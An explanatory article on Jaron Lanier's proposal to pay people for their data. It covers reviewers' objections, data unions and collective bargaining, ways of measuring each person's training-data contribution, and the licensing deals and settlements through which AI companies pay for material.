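The American Economic Association doubts that most people see this as a trade. They think they are using a free service, and people who don't know they are selling something cannot hold out for a better price. Lanier's scheme would at least show them the terms. It would also charge them for Facebook, so they would gain only if they earned more than they spent. The New Inquiry expects popular bloggers to gain and many people with ordinary jobs to lose money. Brito's point therefore weakens the promise of a new middle class more than the case for open accounting.

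### What would money do to voluntary work?

In his Washington Post review, Morozov asked how many online services would survive under Lanier's payment system. He thought Wikipedia, for example, attracted far more authors as a nonprofit than it would as a start-up. When Been raised this with Lanier, he replied that readers, rather than Wikipedia, would pay the contributors directly.

This changes who pays, but Morozov was asking about the editors' motives. An editor who corrects a date for pleasure may feel differently about doing it for a thousandth of a cent, whoever pays. Payment would also give editors a reason to rewrite each other's sentences, since the latest editor would collect the royalties. The scheme could try to prevent this by crediting earlier versions, but then someone would have to judge how much each change was worth.

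Lanier may not mind if Wikipedia loses some volunteers. In his 2014 speech he regretted that a single online encyclopedia had replaced several printed ones, each with its own point of view. Paying authors might bring back some of that variety, but readers would then have to pay for something they now get free, which would be hardest for the poorest.

Hugues worries that under Lanier's system, instead of becoming serfs, "we all become hustlers." If every message earns or costs money, work and free time become hard to tell apart, and people may wonder whether a friend is writing only to collect a dime.

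Lucas describes two of Lanier's ideas for reducing the effort involved. Companies in a "decision-reduction" industry would handle small transactions on people's behalf, and economic "avatars" would let people choose a general style of paying, such as installments or one-off purchases. But Hugues is also concerned that people would see friendship as a source of income, and software that collected the money quietly would not fully remove that concern.

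Reviewers also object to the universal identity. Hugues finds it strange that Lanier objects to spying by Google and Facebook, then proposes an ID that would make everyone easier to track. Brito asks what would keep the authorities who issue the IDs from abusing them. The best reply is that companies and governments already identify people in secret, while two-way links would let people see who was using their data. That would be an improvement for someone who shops and posts under their own name, but a permanent record of who wrote what could endanger a dissident or an abused spouse in hiding, and a payment would do little to make up for that.

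MIT Technology Review's *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013) rejects paying people for data as an answer to surveillance and calls for a "civic solution", citing a threat to democracy. A person can sell their own data at a price they like and still help a company make guesses about their neighbors, a harm that the individual sale doesn't account for.

### Why not just tax the companies?

The New Inquiry's main objection is that Lanier's system is far more complicated than it needs to be. If a few companies have most of the money, the reviewer would take some of it and give it to people in need. The review also notes that Lanier's payments would go to people who are active online, so a laid-off factory worker with little time for the internet, or little interest in it, would get almost nothing. A tax could pay for a benefit that reached that worker.

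Lanier distrusts this approach partly because he fears socialism, which he regards as the likely result if the middle class collapses. He also doubts that governments can keep up with technology well enough to regulate it, and would rather build economic rules into the network's design. In his 2014 speech he also argued that unpaid data work shrinks the economy and leads to austerity, and that this rules out a basic income.

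Lanier's financial argument for nanopayments is weak. The money would have to come largely from the companies that profit from data, and a government could tax those same profits to fund benefits. Either plan needs enough political power to make the companies pay. His arguments about dignity and independence are stronger. A royalty recognizes that someone contributed, and a legislature can cut a benefit more easily than it can take away property. But these arguments appeal mostly to people who have contributed something valuable. For everyone else, a benefit is worth more than a right to a few dollars in royalties.

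Pat Kane, reviewing the book for The Independent, proposed another alternative: treating siren servers as future public utilities and making them accountable, as governments once did with railways and water systems. He thought Lanier's plan could become a "contractual nightmare", with lawyers arguing over every nanopayment.

It is also unclear who would build the system. Lucas reports that Lanier considers programmers, start-ups, governments and the siren servers, and seems to favor an alliance of siren servers. These companies have the computers and the customers, but they would have to start paying for data they now get free. Lanier asks them to do so because they will eventually need customers with money to spend. Each company would do better if its rivals paid and it didn't, so the alliance would be hard to hold together without a law.

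### Reviews and prizes

Reviewers generally liked Lanier's diagnosis much better than his cure, though Brito rejected both. Hugues called the diagnosis convincing and praised Lanier for thinking on a large scale, but found his alternative deeply flawed. Salon's reviewer also considered the diagnosis more important than Lanier's hopes for a cure.

Two New York Times writers praised the book highly. Janet Maslin's review, which appeared in Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2013), found it "just as exciting" as Lanier's first book, *You Are Not a Gadget*. The columnist Joe Nocera called it the most important book he had read in 2013, and Simon & Schuster (2014) used his comment to promote the paperback. The technology writer Nicholas Carr reviewed it for Nature alongside a new book by Morozov, one of Lanier's critics. In the excerpt on his blog, Rough Type, Carr judged Lanier's account of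 the internet's defects the "more searching" of the two.

The New York Journal of Books called the book "maddening to read" and the payments unworkable. It also complained that Lanier gives only one example of them, a smart camera that pays everyone in a photograph. That complaint is unfair, since the book also discusses translators and dating sites. The complaint about missing detail is more reasonable, because Lanier often describes who should receive money but rarely says how the network would calculate the amount.

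In 2014 the book won the trade category of the Goldsmith Book Prize (Goldsmith Awards, *2014 Winner, Goldsmith Book Prize*, 2014). The same year Lanier received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. That prize honors a person, although Lanier's website says he won it for *Who Owns the Future?* In its statement, the jury praised his whole career and named the book and the idea of paying people for their contributions among its reasons.

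Martin Schulz, then president of the European Parliament, gave the speech in Lanier's honor, which appears in the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade (2014) collection. The Parliament's translators had helped train the programs that Lanier complained about. Schulz agreed that nobody should treat people's work as a free resource, but he called for a charter of digital rights and stronger copyright, privacy and antitrust laws rather than nanopayments. Lanier himself was cautious about nanopayments when he accepted the prize, calling his plan "only an idea to be tested" and saying that it might well turn out to be "untenable".

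## Has anyone found a workable way to pay people for the data behind AI?

AI companies now pay for some of the material behind their models, and a few contracts tie payment to use. But nobody has built the general system of nanopayments that Lanier described in 2013. Lanier has since revised his plan to have organizations bargain on behalf of groups of people. Computer scientists have been working out how to measure what each person's data contributes.

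### Data as labor

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of thinking about data. Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, who both worked at Microsoft, were among its five authors. If data is capital, it is a by-product that belongs to whichever company collects it, and people who lose their jobs to AI must live on a basic income or find work that machines can't do. If data is labor, it belongs to the people who produce it, and paying them encourages them to produce more and better data.

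The paper explains growth better than the book did. Companies get plenty of free data about what people watch and buy, because people produce it while using free services. Data about how people do their jobs is scarcer, since workers expect pay and employers keep their records private. AI developers often hire strangers to label examples, though the people who produced the examples would have understood them better. Paying those people could improve AI as well as spread its profits.

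The evidence on bargaining power supports this argument less than its proponents suggest. They think the largest companies have monopsony power, the power of a dominant buyer to hold down what it pays. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, experiments with randomly varied wages found that an employer who cut pay by 10 percent would lose well under 10 percent of the work. People who earned loyalty points for searching on Microsoft's Bing responded to pay even less. So companies can pay very little and lose few contributors. But higher pay would also bring in few extra searches, and would mostly redistribute money from companies to contributors. The growth argument depends on people supplying better data for more money, which can't be tested by counting searches.

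### Why one person bargains badly

In *The Future of Work*, Lanier proposed pricing a person's data by how much worse a translation, a robot or a city's design would be without it. People could set their own prices around that estimate, charging more if they cared about privacy.

Lanier's rule fails in a simple case. Suppose Ana and Ben have both translated "es muy cara" as "is very expensive". A translation company earns $1 from the phrase, and its program needs only one copy to learn it. If the company lost either copy, it would still earn $1 using the other. Each contribution is therefore worth nothing under the rule, although the company would lose the whole dollar if it had neither.

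The company can use the same reasoning in a negotiation by telling each translator that it doesn't need them, but this won't work if Ana and Ben negotiate together. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues therefore suggest a "data labor union" that could cut off a company's access to members' data. They think a strike might work especially well on a social network, where friends would press each other not to break it.

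Such a union would need nearly everyone to join. If 60 translators have supplied the phrase and 59 strike, the company can still use the last one's copy. That translator could then charge almost the full dollar, which gives every striker a reason to leave the union.

People can go on a data strike by withholding or deleting their data, but a small strike may do little damage because extra data usually brings diminishing returns, as Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Leverage*. A targeted strike could do more, for example if fans of one film genre withheld their ratings and spoiled the recommendations for it. Deleting a post also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it unless the company retrains or deletes the model. Regulators can sometimes force a company to do this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos along with the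 facial recognition models it had trained on them.

### Mediators and collective bargaining

Lanier and Weyl proposed a more general form of the union, "mediators of individual data" (MIDs), in "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society", published by Harvard Business Review in September 2018. Sloane (2019), in *Our Industry Should Consider Becoming Advocates for Data Dignity*, traces the idea of data dignity to that article. According to Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity*, a mediator would be bigger than an individual but smaller than a nation, and would handle data requests and payments for its members. People who preferred a free service to payment could still choose one after seeing what the company had collected.

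This differs considerably from the book, which relied on people paying each other directly. A mediator with millions of members would itself be a hub, with the kind of detailed records that make a siren server powerful. *Data Unions*, an article in the California Law Review, proposes that the organizations be democratically elected, which would offer some protection. They would negotiate what companies could do with the data as well as the price. That matters because whenever one person discloses or withholds data, "countless others are affected", as Matt Prewitt of the nonprofit RadicalxChange writes in P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions*.

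By 2025 the emphasis on groups was explicit. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes data dignity as "just collective bargaining over data value". Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make the economic argument in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero, however much it cost to produce. Copyright, secrecy and public funding have kept people producing it anyway. AI weakens copyright's protection because it can extract an article's facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't cover, without repeating the wording. A newspaper may spend months on an investigation, only for a chatbot to give away the results on the day they are published.

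They propose that journalists, researchers and artists pool their rights and let trusted organizations negotiate with AI companies. Governments would have to confirm that this is legal, since antitrust law generally stops independent sellers from agreeing on prices. RadicalxChange's *EU Data Union Strategy* calls for the European Union to go further and support prices for whole sectors, which AI companies could not avoid by dealing with sellers who hadn't joined the pool.

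Sector-wide prices would solve the problem of the sixtieth translator, but they would also exclude some users who could have benefited from the information without making anyone else worse off. The richest AI companies could afford the fees more easily than a university or a start-up, so bargaining might increase the concentration of power that Vincent and colleagues want to reduce. These effects would depend largely on whether small users paid less.

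### Should people be able to sell their data?

A right to sell data is most tempting to people who need the money. In *I never paid for it in my life*, a 2019 reply to Lanier, Grossman points out that Google had paid homeless people in Atlanta to let it scan their faces for a more diverse training set. In *We Should Be Paid To Not Interact With the Internet* (2019), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard worries that payment would lead people to supply more data to systems that might be used to control them, "especially for those who lose their jobs to AI".

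Sellers also can't know how their data will be used. Grossman's example is people who posted pictures of their children on Flickr, years before its owner offered users' photos to researchers for training AI. A mediator could find out more about the buyers than an individual could, but it couldn't have foreseen that use either.

In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) deny that personal data is an ordinary commodity. They want the law to prohibit some uses even when people have nominally agreed to them. They think the public should share in the value of data, but without putting a price on dignity. This approach would protect poor people from having to sell their data, but it would deny them the income. It suits faces and medical records better than translations, which people write to sell.

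The amounts Lanier suggested could certainly create pressure. Grossman cites Lanier's estimate that a household of four might earn $20,000 a year. For about 330 million Americans, that would total $1.65 trillion a year, more than eight times the combined worldwide revenue of Facebook and Google's parent company in 2018. The estimate makes sense only as a forecast for a much larger data economy.

### Dividing the credit

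A mediator that won some money would still have to divide it. One method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It imagines people joining a project one at a time and records how much each adds on arrival. Each person's share is their average addition over all possible orders:

share of person *i* = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of people who joined before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the value of a system trained on their data alone. Whichever of Ana and Ben joins first adds $1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each of them 50 cents, so the shares add up to the full dollar.

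The Shapley value solves the problem of duplicates, but it allows fraud. If Ben uploads his translation again under a false name, the method counts three equal contributors. Ben collects 67 cents and Ana's share falls to 33. To prevent this, a payment system would need to verify identities reliably, which brings back the privacy objections to Lanier's original plan.

Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the value of a model trained on the data from every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and thirty can form more than a billion.

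Influence functions are a cheaper alternative. They estimate what would happen if a developer removed one training example, without retraining the model. The calculation starts with the direction in which the example pushed the model's weights, then estimates whether undoing that push would make a particular answer worse:

change in error ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(example)

The two *g* terms are gradients, which measure how small changes in the weights affect the error on the answer and on the training example. *H* measures how those effects change as the weights move, and *n* is the number of training examples. Because the formula approximates Lanier's rule, it also gives very little credit to anyone whose contribution has a close substitute.

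Researchers have since applied data attribution to much larger models. In 2023 a team at Anthropic used influence functions on language models with up to 52 billion weights and found that typical outputs drew on many training passages. In 2024 Google researchers searched a training collection of 160 billion tokens, or word fragments, for the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-weight model. The passages that influenced an answer often didn't state the relevant fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. The designers of a royalty system would have to choose between paying the person who reported a fact and paying people whose writing made the model more likely to repeat it.

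Methods for measuring the contribution of training data still trade accuracy against computation. MAGIC, a method published in 2025 by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly in tests, but it has to work back through the whole training process for each answer. This makes it useful for research but far too expensive for calculating a royalty of a fraction of a cent. Another method, In-Run Data Shapley, adds little computation because it estimates contributions during training. Its results apply only to that training run, so the same data could earn a different amount if the company trained the model again.

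### A trial run for data dividends

Even accurate measurements wouldn't settle how much each person should be paid. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), Vincent, Li and colleagues simulated payments for ten tasks, including predicting incomes, detecting spam and judging whether product reviews were favorable. They trained three kinds of model, used influence functions to estimate how much each training example helped, and converted the estimates into shares of a fixed sum.

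The conversion was necessary because some examples make a model worse, and the researchers assumed that nobody would have to pay for having supplied one. They tried four formulas:

- **Shift** raises every score by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes zero.
- **Absolute value** rewards harmful examples as much as helpful ones, since a harmful example can reveal a flaw in the model.
- **Clipping** pays nothing for harmful examples.
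- **Binning** pays everyone in the upper half twice as much as everyone in the lower half.

The choice of formula greatly affected how equal the payments were. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. When each person supplied one example, shifting produced nearly equal payments. Absolute value and clipping produced some scores around 80, about twice the figure for American incomes. In the income task, absolute value gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. Across demographic comparisons, clipping gave the worse-paid group a median payment that averaged 24 percent of the other group's.

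On Amazon and Yelp, where some people write far more reviews than others, shifting the scores still produced very unequal payments. Adding up each person's scores before shifting them brought the Gini index down to 1.6 or less. But if everyone gets almost the same amount, there is little reason to measure their contributions. A flat payment would have the same effect, cost less, and not require anyone to inspect the company's model.

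The measurements were also poor for the most complex models. For logistic regression, a simple statistical method, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing an example averaged 0.93. For a neural network that classified images, it was 0.24, although it rose to 0.79 for the fifty most influential examples. The method could therefore find exceptional contributions but ranked ordinary ones poorly, a serious weakness in a plan meant to support a middle class.

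The simulation used small models and simple tasks, and couldn't show how people would behave once money was involved. Its warning about formulas still applies to any scheme that pays people according to their influence on a model.

### What AI companies pay for

Existing payments avoid most of these calculations. They usually go to organizations that already own something valuable and can sue or block access.

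| Arrangement | Who gets paid | For what | Does payment follow use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | Authors and publishers | Pirated copies of books | No, each book earns a fixed sum |
| Publishing licenses | Publishers, and sometimes authors | Training, or showing material in answers | Usually not, though some newer contracts pay by use |
| Music licenses | Labels, music publishers and participating artists | Training and AI-generated music | Sometimes, but most terms are secret |
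| Pay-per-crawl | Website owners | Each page an AI company's software collects | Only the collection, not later answers |
| RSL standard | Website owners | Whatever uses their terms cover | It can, if the AI company agrees |

The Anthropic settlement is worth $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors and publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books by July, when a federal judge gave final approval. An earlier judge in the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. The money therefore compensates for piracy, and under that ruling a company that bought its copies would owe authors no royalty for training on them.

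The first installment is about 70 percent of each award, according to the Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that payments of $2,203.56 per book started in the week of November 23. By default, the author of a traditionally published book splits this equally with the publisher and gets about $1,100. Anthropic's stock market listing made its last $450 million due within 30 days, according to *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026).

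Even a single payment for a known list of books has been hard to distribute. In October a textbook authors' group complained to the judge that the process for disputed claims was confusing, buggy and favored publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026). Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* describes an appeal by two law firms that the court excluded from the fees. These disputes make Pat Kane's warning about lawyers arguing over every nanopayment look reasonable.

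Licensing deals cover future use as well. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. The money goes to the news companies, and their journalists have no automatic right to a share. Microsoft's 2024 deal with the book publisher HarperCollins, by contrast, let authors refuse and offered them half of a $5,000 fee per title for a three-year license. Microsoft's 2025 deal with the magazine publisher People Inc. pays by use, which is closer to what Lanier wanted, although the publisher still collects the money.

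In music, Universal settled its lawsuit against the AI song generator Udio in 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and its rival Suno. All three agreements included licenses for new services, but the companies kept most financial terms private. The Swedish royalty society STIM went further that year with a license that requires software to trace which songs influenced an AI-generated one. This is the closest existing arrangement to Lanier's plan. It needs a register of works and an organization that collects payments for songwriters, both of which already existed. The license's fairness depends on the tracing software, which has the same problems as other data attribution.

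Pay-per-crawl is much simpler. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, began testing it in July 2025. A site owner sets a price per request, and an AI company must pay it for its crawler to get the page. If the price is one cent, the company pays one cent to collect an article once, whether the article helps with one answer or a million. The site owner gets the money even if someone else wrote the text, as with a forum post.

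Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, lets websites publish their terms in a form that crawlers can read. Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed its launch in September 2025. Website owners can ask for a fee per crawl or for "pay-per-inference", a charge each time a model uses their material in an answer, which is in principle a nanopayment. But the standard can't make an AI company accept the terms, and owners can't count the uses inside a model, so they have to rely on the AI company's own figures.
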